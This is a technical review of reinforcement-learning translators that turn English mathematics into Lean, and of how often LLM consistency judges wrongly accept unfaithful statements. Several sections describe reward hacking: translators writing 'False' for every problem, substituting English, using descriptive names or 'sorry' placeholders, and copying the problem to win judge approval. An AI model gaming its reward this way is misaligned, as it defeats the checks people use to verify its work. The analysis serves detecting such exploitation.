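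Some of the improvement is real. In a problem that defines yₙ = xₙ₋₁ + 2xₙ for n ≥ 2, the fine-tuned model left out the condition on n and the reinforced model included it. But the average doesn't distinguish such corrections from gains due to better names, even on PutnamBench, where Shebzukhov considers the gain more trustworthy. The paper proposes adding the compiler to the reward, which would exclude English notes but not descriptive names. Replacing every name with a neutral one before the back-translation would remove the descriptive names, and would also be a sensible precaution for judges that read Lean directly.

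The penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help here, because a new theorem name changes only a few tokens and so adds little to the penalty. The penalty is much larger for a translator that writes `False` for every problem, since that changes nearly all of its behavior.

### Crude and subtle exploits

The exploits in the ablations are crude, and a second check of a different kind catches them easily, since the judge rejects `False` and the compiler rejects English. Subtler faults pass the compiler and can also pass a judge. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system that corrects errors of meaning in formal statements, lists dropped constraints, leaked answers and empty placeholders among the faults that the compiler can't detect.

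A placeholder uses `sorry` where a definition should be. A translator that can't define "holomorphic" could write `def Holo (f : ℂ → ℂ) : Prop := sorry` and then state a theorem about functions that satisfy `Holo`. The code compiles and reads well, but `Holo` has no content. *Sage* therefore counts outputs that contain more than one `sorry`. This is only a warning sign, because PutnamBench's own references use a second `sorry` to leave room for an answer.

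Mechanical tests can also check for several other faults. Three of the tests below are suggestions that none of the groups above describes using: the renaming, the search for divisions, and the use of `assumption`, a Lean command that succeeds if a hypothesis already states the goal.

| Fault | Compiles | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| `False` for every problem | Yes | A judge |
| English in place of Lean | No | The compiler |
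| A name that repeats the problem | Yes | Neutral names before scoring |
| A placeholder definition | Yes | Counting `sorry` |
| The goal among the hypotheses | Yes | Trying `assumption` |
| Whole-number division by mistake | Yes | A search for divisions between whole numbers |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Yes | A proof of `False` from the hypotheses, if a prover finds one |
| A missing or altered condition | Yes | A judge, a reference or a human reader |

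The ablations can't be used to estimate how common the subtle faults are, because Huang and colleagues measured success with the same kinds of check that produced the reward. The 26.15% of ProofNet problems counted as solved under the full reward include any vacuous or weakened statements that the judge missed. Missing conditions are the hardest faults to find, because a statement that lacks one can be consistent and difficult to prove but still be a different theorem. When there is no reference, only the judge can keep such a statement from earning the full reward during training.

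## How often the judges are wrong and what that does to training

A consistency judge can err by rejecting a faithful statement or by accepting an unfaithful one (a false acceptance). Its recall is the share of faithful statements it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unfaithful statements it rejects. Researchers can measure these rates only on statements they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, and the results depend heavily on where the unfaithful statements come from.

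### Errors written by a language model

The easiest way to get unfaithful statements is to damage correct ones, and Huang and colleagues did this to test three judges for FormaRL. They measured recall by giving each judge the miniF2F and ProofNet problems with their reference formalizations and counting how many it accepted. To measure specificity, they had a language model add, remove or alter conditions or conclusions in the statements, and counted how many of the altered versions each judge rejected. Each cell gives recall and then specificity, in percent.

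| Judge | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29 / 92.22 | 78.59 / 79.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52 / 98.57 | 76.82 / 93.53 |
| GPT-4o | 84.22 / 97.95 | 72.51 / 90.84 |

All three judges did worse on undergraduate mathematics. On ProofNet, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored the finished translators, accepted 20% of the spoiled statements. DeepSeek-V3, which gave most of the training rewards, accepted 6.5%.

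In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on errors that were harder to spot. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write wrong versions of the reference formalizations for 800 problems. They kept four per problem, all of which compiled and were more than 95% identical to the reference, character by character. QwQ-32B accepted 8.3% of the wrong versions and 67.6% of the references. Qwen3-32B accepted 9.5% and 73.7%, respectively. Requiring both models to approve a statement reduced false acceptance to 5.8%, but it also reduced recall to 59.7%.

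If the two models made mistakes independently, they would both accept a wrong version 0.8% of the time (0.083 × 0.095). The actual rate is seven times higher, so the models largely miss the same errors.

### Errors from real formalizations

Two other test sets use unintentional mistakes. For *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 500 pairs of problems and Lean statements, half of them correct. Of the 250 incorrect statements, 200 compile but failed a human check of their meaning. The other 50 don't compile and come with the compiler's error message, which should make them easy to reject.

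Chen and colleagues built ConsistencyCheck from 859 human-written statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. Two of their six annotators, all senior PhD students with Lean experience, judged each statement independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled disagreements. In one ProofNet exercise, the task is to show that a root of a polynomial with constant term √11 is algebraic over the rationals of degree at most 80. The Lean statement has 11 instead of √11 and "less than 80" instead of "at most 80".

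Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best accuracy on ConsistencyCheck, at 85.8%. It accepted 96.9% of the faithful statements, but 15.6% of the statements it accepted were wrong. Together these figures imply that it accepted about 37% of the unfaithful statements. The same calculation gives about 34% for CriticLean-14B, which supplied ReForm's final training reward, and 25% for Qwen3-235B, which scored its critiques and its test results. (These rates are approximate, because the published scores don't quite agree on how many items were wrong.)

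The next table compares the specificity of several judges across the tests, in percent. In the first column, the figures for the first two judges are Huang and colleagues' results on ProofNet, and the rest are for Guo and colleagues' near-identical statements.

| Judge | Errors written by a model | CriticLean's benchmark | ConsistencyCheck (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.7 | 32.0 | |
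| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 40.0 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.5 | 75.2 | |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7 | 79.2 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | | 79.2 | 75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | | 82.8 | 63 |

Every judge with more than one result did worse on real errors than on invented ones, or worse on errors by human experts than on the mixed set from *CriticLean*. The prompts differed between studies, but GPT-4o's drop from 91% to 40% is probably too large for that alone to explain. Errors that a model was asked to insert may be easier for other models to recognize than a translator's real mistakes, which were already plausible to a language model. Small edits are evidently not hard to detect, since QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B caught over 90% of them.

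### When the reference is wrong

Huang and colleagues measured recall on the assumption that every reference in miniF2F and ProofNet was right, but Chen and colleagues' annotators found errors in 16.4% and 38.5% of them. If a share e of the references is wrong, the measured figure mixes the judge's true recall R with its false acceptance rate F on those wrong references:

$$\text{measured recall} = (1-e)\,R + e\,F$$

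For DeepSeek-V3 on ProofNet, this gives 0.7682 = 0.615R + 0.385F. Even if the judge accepted every correct reference (R = 1), it must also have accepted about 40% of the wrong ones (F = 0.40). By this calculation, 40% is the lowest possible rate for wrong references, yet DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 6.5% of model-generated errors. Its true recall was probably higher than reported, between 77% and 100%, because some of the rejections counted as mistakes were correct.

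The calculation assumes that both groups used the same version of ProofNet and would agree on what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues were strict. For instance, they marked a miniF2F statement as wrong if it included the problem's answer when the English text did not.

Li and colleagues found the same distortion with SemantEq, which recognized 242 equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif. That was 51.4% of all equivalent pairs under the published labels and 65.6% after the group corrected the labels.

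### Grading each condition separately

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole statement can easily overlook a missing condition. LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues use to evaluate Mathesis, therefore grades a statement part by part. A language model first splits the English problem into its premises and conclusions. A second model compares each part with the Lean code and grades it as a perfect match (1), a minor inconsistency (0.5) or a major inconsistency (0). A formula then combines the grades into a score between 0 and 1, and a statement with any major inconsistency scores 0.

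The formula is a Sugeno integral, a method for combining ratings on several criteria. For each grade level, it takes the smaller of the level and the weight of the parts that reach it, and the final score is the larger of the two results. If three of a problem's four parts match perfectly and one has a minor inconsistency, the result at level 1 is 0.75, because the perfect parts have a weight of 3/4. At level 0.5, all four parts count, with a penalty for the minor inconsistency, but the result can't exceed 0.5. The score is therefore 0.75, above the 0.6 threshold that Yu and colleagues used. With two minor inconsistencies, the score would be 0.5 and the statement would fail. As the formula is written, the penalties never affect the outcome, and the score is the share of parts that match perfectly.

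On a human-labelled subset of Gaokao-Formal, LeanScorer accepted 89% of the correct statements, and 94% of the statements it accepted were correct. A plain judge built on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, accepted all the correct statements, but only 73% of what it accepted was correct. LeanScorer therefore accepted about 85% fewer incorrect statements.

*Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) later compared LeanScorer with human labels for all the outputs of two translators on one data set. LeanScorer's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.766, compared with 0.603 for a plain judge. But LeanScorer sometimes reported a major inconsistency where a translator had correctly turned one English condition into several Lean hypotheses.

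Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *FormalRx* that LeanScorer rejected only 49% of the unfaithful statements in ConsistencyCheck. LeanScorer's tolerance for minor inconsistencies could be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues count an omitted function domain as minor, but in Lean such an omission can make a theorem false.

### Training a judge

Peng and colleagues trained their judges with the same algorithm that others use for translators. They used 4,000 statements, half correct and half incorrect, with expert feedback. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the expert's label and the format is right. Because the labels come from people, the judge can't earn a reward by getting another model to accept its answer.

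GRPO training mainly made Qwen3-32B a stricter judge. On the group's benchmark, its specificity rose from 75.2% to 85.6%, but its recall fell from 96.0% to 88.4%. Its overall accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, to 87.0%, still below the 89.2% that Gemini-2.5-Pro reached without special training. Training made the older Qwen2.5-32B too strict, and its recall fell from 91.6% to 60.4%.

Wang and colleagues trained FormalRx-8B to diagnose errors as well as detect them. They sorted translation errors into 28 types, such as misused quantifiers, shifted summation ranges and accidental whole-number division. Claude Sonnet 4 then inserted errors of these types into 17,825 correct statements. After discarding versions that didn't compile or whose error type was unclear, the group had 52,521 incorrect statements, each labeled with the error's type, location and correction. They trained FormalRx-8B on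 most of this data by supervised fine-tuning and held out 7,030 examples for testing.

On the test set, its F1 score for detecting errors was 0.88. F1 combines the share of real errors that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right, and it depends on how common errors are. About three quarters of the test statements are incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would score 0.855. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly did this. It scored 0.858 and, by the published figures, rejected about 95% of the correct statements.

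FormalRx-8B was much more balanced, with a specificity of 84% and an implied recall of 82%. On ConsistencyCheck, its specificity fell to 65% and its F1 to 0.596. Among the untrained general models on ConsistencyCheck, GPT-5.2 rejected 87% of the unfaithful statements but also more than a third of the faithful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected hardly any faithful statements but accepted half of the unfaithful ones. GPT-5-mini had the best F1, 0.740, but still accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements.

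Labels can be more reliable for problems that an automatic solver can settle. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations into logical formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If a translation changes "greater than" to "less than", Z3 may well still find that the conditions can be met, so its verdict doesn't reveal the error. But Z3 can also test whether the translation and a reference imply each other. The group used these tests to label 2,591 translations, added 732 references deliberately damaged in ways that left Z3's verdict unchanged, and trained a 27-billion-parameter model to classify translations as right or wrong. The model's input is only the problem and the translation, and its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

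On 950 translations, this score had a 0.961 probability of ranking a correct translation above an incorrect one (the AUROC). Back-translation scored 0.578 on a smaller set, barely better than chance. A graded score of this kind could give GRPO useful reward differences between outputs. The method is harder to apply to Lean because Lean has no procedure that can decide every equivalence.

SemantEq is a way to get more such labels from Lean. In one version, a language model writes the equivalence proofs and a separate program audits them. The audit is needed because any two provable theorems can be proved equivalent in Lean's logic, even if they mean different things. With two of the four prompts that Li and colleagues tried, the model proved about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent in this sense. The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. With the best prompt, it accepted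 81.1% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 65.4% for the automatic search on the same pairs.

### How many rewarded statements are correct

Specificity alone doesn't show how much of the reward goes to faithful translations. That also depends on how often the translator is right. Let p be the share of compiling statements that are faithful, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The share of rewarded statements that are faithful, called precision, is then:

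$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

Suppose a translator writes 1,000 statements that compile, and 500 of them are faithful. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's error rates on ProofNet would accept 384 of the faithful statements and 32 of the unfaithful ones, so 92% of the rewards would go to faithful statements. If the problems are harder and only 50 statements are faithful, the judge would accept 38 of those and 61 of the 950 unfaithful ones, and only 38% of the rewards would go to faithful statements. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but on the harder problems it sees far fewer faithful statements and many more unfaithful ones.

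The next table gives the precision for several judges, in percent.

| Judge and source of its error rates | 50% faithful | 20% faithful | 5% faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, invented errors on ProofNet | 92 | 75 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same test | 79 | 49 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in agreement, near-identical errors | 91 | 72 | 35 |
| CriticLean-14B, ConsistencyCheck | 72 | 39 | 12 |

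The last row is probably too pessimistic for training, because a translator makes many mistakes that are cruder than those of the human experts behind ConsistencyCheck. Even so, it suggests that on the hardest problems most of ReForm's rewards may have gone to unfaithful statements. Training can still succeed with an imperfect judge because, as the table also shows, a larger share of the rewards goes to faithful statements as the translator improves.

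The same dependence makes it hard to compare judges by precision. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had accepted, and scored only three below the threshold for a faithful translation. That is a precision of 98%, but the same two judges would have lower precision with a weaker translator. And because the review covered only accepted translations, it doesn't measure how many good ones the judges rejected.

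### Corrected scores

Judge errors also affect comparisons between trained translators. The judge may wrongly accept any incorrect statement that compiles, so a translator can raise its score just by producing more statements that compile, even if they are wrong.

In FormaRL's uproof results with one attempt per problem, the translator trained with the weaker judge scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the one trained with DeepSeek-V3, but its statements also compiled 9.9 points more often. If all the additional compiling statements were wrong and the evaluator accepted 20.3% of them, the rate at which it accepted wrong statements on ProofNet, they would add 2.0 points, almost the whole difference. Correcting both scores for the evaluator's recall and specificity gives each translator a true success rate of about 10%.

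That estimate depends on the evaluator's specificity, which was measured with invented errors. If the evaluator really accepts 35% of unfaithful statements, the corrected figures are 4% for the translator trained with the weaker judge and 7% for the other, which reverses the reported order.

### Eight attempts

Repeated attempts wear down even a good judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejects a wrong ProofNet statement with probability 0.7968. If a translator submits eight wrong statements for the same problem and the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability that it rejects all eight is:

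$$0.7968^8 \approx 0.1625$$

Huang and colleagues report that the judge's specificity with eight attempts is 16.25%, so at least one wrong statement gets through in the other 84% of cases. For miniF2F the figure is 52.31%, which is 0.9222⁸. They therefore judge only the first output that compiles. In practice a judge's mistakes aren't independent. It may reject the same error every time, which makes specificity fall more slowly as attempts are added, or accept it every time, in which case a single attempt is enough to let the error through.

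Peng and colleagues' pipeline for producing training data resubmits a problem until the compiler and the judge both accept a translation. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6% passed on the first attempt and 52.8% within 200 attempts. On 50 problems checked by hand, adding the judge to the compiler raised the share of correct translations from 54% to 84%. But even after a stronger judge filtered the collection again, reviewers found only 73% of the checked translations of online forum problems correct. These problems make up 70% of the finished collection.

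### How GRPO treats a false acceptance

GRPO samples a group of outputs for each problem. If the translator can't yet translate a problem and all eight outputs in a group compile but are wrong, a judge with DeepSeek-V3's specificity of 93.53% has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of them. With 16 outputs, as in ReForm, the chance is 66%.

If the judge wrongly accepts one translation in a group of eight and rejects the rest, that translation gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct one would. The other seven get −0.38, though they are no worse. If the judge had correctly rejected all eight, their rewards would have been identical and the group would have had no effect. So on problems beyond the translator's ability, a yes-or-no reward produces a training signal only when the judge makes a mistake. Filters that drop groups with identical rewards make this worse, because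 the only groups they keep from such problems contain a false acceptance.

Whether these errors push the translator in a consistent direction depends on how the judge makes them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a judge that accepts every correct output with one fixed probability and every wrong output with another. They show that the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by

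$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = r - (1-s)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, J is positive and training gradually removes the wrong outputs. Errors by the judge make this slower without changing the final result. If J is negative, training removes the correct outputs instead. The group confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a small model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards.

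For DeepSeek-V3 on ProofNet, J is 0.70, well above zero. When 5% of the outputs are correct, the average advantage of correct outputs is 2.3 higher than that of incorrect ones, about half the 4.6 gap that a perfect judge would give. By this analysis, the lone false acceptances largely cancel out over many groups, because the judge accepts a different kind of wrong statement each time.

Real judges miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. A judge might accept 77% of correct statements but 95% of those with one particular mistake, such as a whole-number division that looks like an ordinary fraction. For that mistake J is −0.18, and training would favour it over the correct translation, even though the judge's average specificity is high. FormaRL's experiment without the compiler came close to this. The judge approved 75% of the outputs in which the translator copied the English problem,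 which is about the rate at which it accepts correct statements, and copying is much easier than translating.

Experiments on tasks other than autoformalization support both parts of this account. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random errors in its rewards. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 when 10% of correct answers went unrewarded, and 46.8 when 10% of wrong answers were rewarded. Both losses were small, but false acceptances lowered the score more than false rejections did.

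*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural gaps in test suites for programs instead of adding random errors. In three model families, wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common overall during training, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance. An average over all problems can therefore hide bad habits that the model learns on some of them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

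### Adding another check

An obvious remedy is to require a second judge or test. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, prove limits on what this can achieve when a model revises a translation until it passes every check. With the original checks, let c be the share of problems for which this process returns a correct translation, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. The new check rejects a share f of those correct translations and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. For the new share of wrong translations, w′, they show:

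$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f$$

Adding a check can increase the share of problems that end with a wrong translation. This happens when the new check rejects a correct translation, the process continues, and a later wrong version passes. Suppose the original checks return a correct translation for 50% of problems and a wrong one for 20%. A new check with DeepSeek-V3's error rates on ProofNet would reject 23.2% of the correct translations and accept 6.5% of the wrong ones. The share of problems with a wrong translation could then be anywhere from 1.3% to 31.6%, compared with 20% before. A check that never rejects a correct translation can't increase this share.

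The result assumes the same sequence of candidate translations with and without the new check, so it doesn't cover training, where changing the reward also changes the statements that the translator writes later. Rad and colleagues' formula is a better guide to training, and it shows a drawback of stricter judging. Requiring QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B to agree lowers J to 0.54, from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B alone, because the loss of recall outweighs the drop in false acceptance. The difference in average advantage falls from 1.30 to 1.15 if half of the outputs are correct, and stays at about 1.93 if 5% are. Adding the second model therefore doesn't help against random errors in either case. It helps training only if it catches mistakes that the first model consistently accepts, and the errors that the two models share limit how often it can do so.

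## Human review and second judges

A translator that has learned to exploit its judge should score higher with that judge than with human reviewers. Because every judge makes mistakes, this gap suggests exploitation only if it is wider than the gap for a translator that never trained on a judge's verdicts.

If people find a share h of a translator's compiling statements faithful, a judge with recall r and false acceptance rate m has an acceptance rate of:

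$$a = r\,h + m\,(1-h)$$

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imperfect judge still ranks translators correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. Exploitation breaks that condition by raising m for one translator.

The gap a − h also depends on h. With r = 0.8 and m = 0.2, the judge would overrate a translator with h = 0.2 by 12 points, rate one with h = 0.5 correctly, and underrate one with h = 0.8 by 12 points. So a − h should be lower for a better translator, even if the judge treats all translators alike.

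### FormaRL's manual review

Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples each from FormaRL's main model and from RAutoformalizer, an earlier translator that learned from fixed pairs. Among the statements that compiled, people accepted 38.8% of FormaRL's and the judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, people accepted 25.0% and the judge accepted 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was therefore higher by 11.6 points for FormaRL and 12.4 points for RAutoformalizer, and the group concluded there was no evidence of reward hacking.

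The judge's two rates seem to come from a much larger sample than the human ones. On 1,000 uproof problems with 16 attempts each, 66.7% of FormaRL's translations compiled and 33.6% also passed the judge, so 50.4% of those that compiled passed. For RAutoformalizer, 65.2% compiled and 24.4% also passed, which gives 37.4%. The human figure of 38.8% can't be a share of exactly 100 statements, but it fits 26 out of 67, and about 67 of 100 problems would have had a compiling translation.

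If so, the difference between the two gaps, −0.8 points, has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Even with 100 compiling statements per translator, the margin would be 14 points. The data are therefore consistent with training having inflated FormaRL's score with the judge by 13 points or more, and 13 points is FormaRL's whole lead over RAutoformalizer in the judge's verdicts. A review of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a widening of 20 to 24 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

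A fair judge would also not produce quite equal gaps, because FormaRL's h is higher. If the judge's recall was 78.6%, as on ProofNet, the figures imply that it accepted 24% of RAutoformalizer's unfaithful statements and 33% of FormaRL's. If it had accepted 24% of the unfaithful statements from both, it would have accepted 45% of FormaRL's compiling statements instead of 50.4%. The five-point excess is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction that exploitation would produce.

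The review also used the wrong judge for this purpose, because the verdicts came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rather than DeepSeek-V3, the usual training judge. Comparing people's verdicts with Qwen's can reveal only tricks that fool both models. Huang and colleagues don't say how many people took part, or whether those people knew which translator had written each statement.

### Other judges for the same outputs

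Huang and colleagues report in an appendix how three judges scored the same outputs from RAutoformalizer and from the FormaRL version that started from DeepSeek-Math-7B. The figures are the percentages of outputs that compiled and passed the judge, with one attempt per problem.

| Judge | ProofNet: RAutoformalizer | ProofNet: FormaRL | uproof: RAutoformalizer | uproof: FormaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
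| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.7 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 27.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5 | 26.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

FormaRL leads under every judge, which the group took as further evidence against reward hacking. If the model had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3 in particular, its lead should be largest with that judge, but it is smallest there. This is better evidence against that kind of exploitation than the manual review.

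But the size of the lead depends heavily on the judge. On uproof it shrinks from 24 problems in 1,000 under Qwen to 11 under GPT-4o and three under DeepSeek-V3. Some of this drop is expected, because Qwen accepts more unfaithful statements than DeepSeek-V3. The two translators had almost the same number of compiling statements, 141 and 144. Based on the judges' error rates on ProofNet, Qwen should accept roughly 11 to 14 more statements than DeepSeek-V3 for either translator. It accepted 11 more for RAutoformalizer and 32 more for FormaRL.

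So this version of FormaRL made an unusual number of mistakes that Qwen missed and DeepSeek-V3 caught. If Qwen was the training judge, this could be a sign that the model learned to exploit it. If the training judge was DeepSeek-V3, as in most of the group's runs, the model may have drifted by chance towards errors that Qwen, a weaker judge, overlooks. Either way, Qwen is the group's main evaluator, and it overstates FormaRL's advantage on unfamiliar problems.

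### People and ReForm

Chen and colleagues had their annotators check ReForm-8B's final translations of the 430 test problems in miniF2F and ProofNet, using the same procedure as for ConsistencyCheck. The annotators found 86.1% of the miniF2F translations and 69.4% of the ProofNet translations correct. The judge, Qwen3-235B, had accepted 87.7% and 65.6%, respectively.

People accepted 210 statements on the first benchmark and 129 on the second, while the judge accepted 214 and 122. The judge's total is slightly lower, so ReForm's scores on these two benchmarks are a fair estimate of how often its translations are right. This result is stronger than FormaRL's and comes from a larger and more careful review.

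Comparing totals is still a weak test for exploitation, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements can cancel out. On ProofNet, 146 statements compiled, and people found 17 of them unfaithful. Suppose the judge accepted 87.7% of the faithful statements, its recall on the ConsistencyCheck benchmark. If it also accepted a quarter of the unfaithful ones, its total would be 117. If it accepted half of them, the total would be 122, the actual figure. But accepting a quarter of them with a recall of 91% would also give 122. With so few unfaithful statements, the total depends almost entirely on recall and is little help in estimating m.

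People reviewed only ReForm's translations in this way, so its gap can't be compared with another translator's. The choice of benchmarks is also unfortunate for this question, because reinforcement learning had raised ReForm's scores by only about three points each on miniF2F and ProofNet, the two that people checked by hand, compared with eight on PutnamBench, which nobody checked.

### A second judge from the training run

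To show that the results don't depend on one judge, Chen and colleagues scored all the translators again with CriticLean-14B, which they call "an independent semantic consistency judge". It is separate from Qwen3-235B but not independent of ReForm, which was trained on rewards from both models and could have learned their weaknesses.

The comparison is still useful because the reward for the final statement came from CriticLean alone. If ReForm had learned to exploit that judge, switching to it should raise ReForm's score more than other translators' scores. The next table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, when CriticLean-14B replaces Qwen3-235B as the judge.

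| Translator | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReForm, 8B | +4.5 | +3.8 | +2.3 |
| ReForm, 32B | 0.0 | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 8B | +5.8 | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 32B | +7.3 | +8.6 | +2.9 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | +0.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 |

Compared with GPT-5, ReForm-8B gains four to seven points from the switch, which is consistent with exploitation. But both versions of Goedel-Formalizer-V2 gain even more on miniF2F and ProofNet, so CriticLean may simply be lenient towards the style of some specialized translators. The switch clearly favours ReForm only on PutnamBench, where the 8B model's lead over its Goedel counterpart grows from 14.4 points to 18.8, but the 32B model's lead hardly changes.

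Chen and colleagues report that ReForm-8B's average lead over the 8B Goedel model is 14.8 points under Qwen3-235B and 18.0 under CriticLean. The increase comes from the 30 AIME problems, where CriticLean accepted four more of ReForm's translations than Qwen3-235B did. Without AIME, the average lead is 13.1 points under Qwen3-235B and 12.9 under CriticLean. For the 32B models, the lead falls from 16.7 points under Qwen3-235B to 12.3 under CriticLean. A weakness specific to CriticLean therefore doesn't explain ReForm's results, but a weakness that both judges share could still contribute to them.

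### Gains measured against judge noise

Chen and colleagues also argue that ReForm's gains are too large to be noise from the judge's errors. They put the 8B model's 14.4-point lead on PutnamBench at 2.5 standard deviations and its 20-point lead on AIME at 3.5. Both figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. That can't be right for both benchmarks, because PutnamBench has 644 problems and AIME has 30, and random errors average out much more over 644 problems.

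On ConsistencyCheck, Qwen3-235B's verdict was wrong for 17.1% of statements. If it made errors at that rate independently on every translation, the difference between two translators' scores on n problems would have a standard deviation of about:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.171 \times 0.829}{n}}$$

The standard deviation is 2.1 points for PutnamBench and 9.7 for AIME, so the leads are about seven and two standard deviations. The PutnamBench result is therefore less vulnerable to random noise than the paper says, and the AIME result is more vulnerable.

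The calculation assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on which translator wrote the statement. Training a translator on the judge's verdicts can make that assumption false. The resulting bias is a bigger concern than random noise, and adding more problems doesn't average it out.

The judge would have to accept ReForm-8B's unfaithful statements more than twice as often as the 8B Goedel model's to produce ReForm's whole lead on PutnamBench. This estimate uses the judge's approximate error rates from ConsistencyCheck, a recall of 87.7% and a false acceptance rate of 25%. At those rates, about 39% of Goedel's translations would be faithful. ReForm would be no better than Goedel if the judge accepted 54% of ReForm's unfaithful statements. Such a large bias seems unlikely, but the human review had too few unfaithful statements that compiled (47) to rule it out. A smaller bias that accounts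 for a few points of the lead is more plausible.

### A competing group's review

The best outside evidence on ReForm comes from a rival group's paper, *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which two experts reviewed translations by four systems, including ReForm-32B and StepFun-Formalizer-32B. The problems came from FATE, a series of benchmarks in abstract and commutative algebra. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, and FATE-H has 100 harder problems. For each problem, the group randomly picked one of each system's eight translations, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion. Each cell gives the percentage that compiled, then the percentage the experts found faithful.

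| Translator | FATE-M | FATE-H |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer, 32B | 42.7 / 36.0 | 16 / 12 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 32B | 75.3 / 68.0 | 38 / 27 |
| ReForm, 32B | 78.7 / 74.0 | 50 / 41 |
| MathForm, 8B | 86.7 / 76.7 | 54 / 42 |

ReForm beats Goedel-Formalizer-V2 by 6 points on FATE-M and 14 on FATE-H. Its compiling statements were also more often faithful, 94% against 90% on FATE-M and 82% against 71% on FATE-H. These experts had no part in ReForm's training and no reason to favour it, so at least some of its advantage over Goedel is real. (The 14-point lead has a margin of error of about 13 points.)

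MathForm was also trained with reinforcement learning, using the same all-or-nothing reward as FormaRL and gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The evaluation judge, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as the training judge and received the same prompt. Pu and colleagues knew that a model may favour the output of its own family, so they used QwQ-32B to judge the fine-tuning data they built with gpt-oss-120b. They didn't take the same precaution in the evaluation.

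With eight attempts per problem, the judge put MathForm ahead of ReForm-32B by 8.7 points on FATE-M and 11 on FATE-H. With one translation per problem, human reviewers put it ahead by 2.7 and 1. The number of attempts may explain the difference, though the judge could also be overrating MathForm, which was trained with its rewards. By the end of training, about 40% of MathForm's single translations of FATE-H problems passed the consistency check. People accepted 42%, so the judge doesn't appear to overrate MathForm on single attempts. A single-attempt score for ReForm would show whether the judge treats the two systems alike, but the paper gives only the eight-attempt result.

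### How far people agree

Human verdicts also vary between reviewers. Zhang and colleagues asked three reviewers to grade Lean translations of university-level statements without seeing the judges' scores. On 59 outputs of Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time. Agreement was 70% to 75% on 69 statements that compiled but that GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, had rejected.

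One of the disputed statements is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions, so the Lean theorem is false. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

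Some disagreements have no right answer, because a sentence taken from a textbook can depend on conventions given elsewhere in the book. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) withheld that context from 146 pairs of English and Lean statements. For 85 of the pairs, it was then impossible to tell whether the Lean version was faithful.

A strict reviewer could produce a 12-point gap like FormaRL's even if the translator exploited nothing. Strictness does little to distort a comparison of two translators if the same people review both without knowing which is which. But it makes comparing the human scores of FormaRL, ReForm and MathForm risky.

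### Outside evaluations that leave the question open

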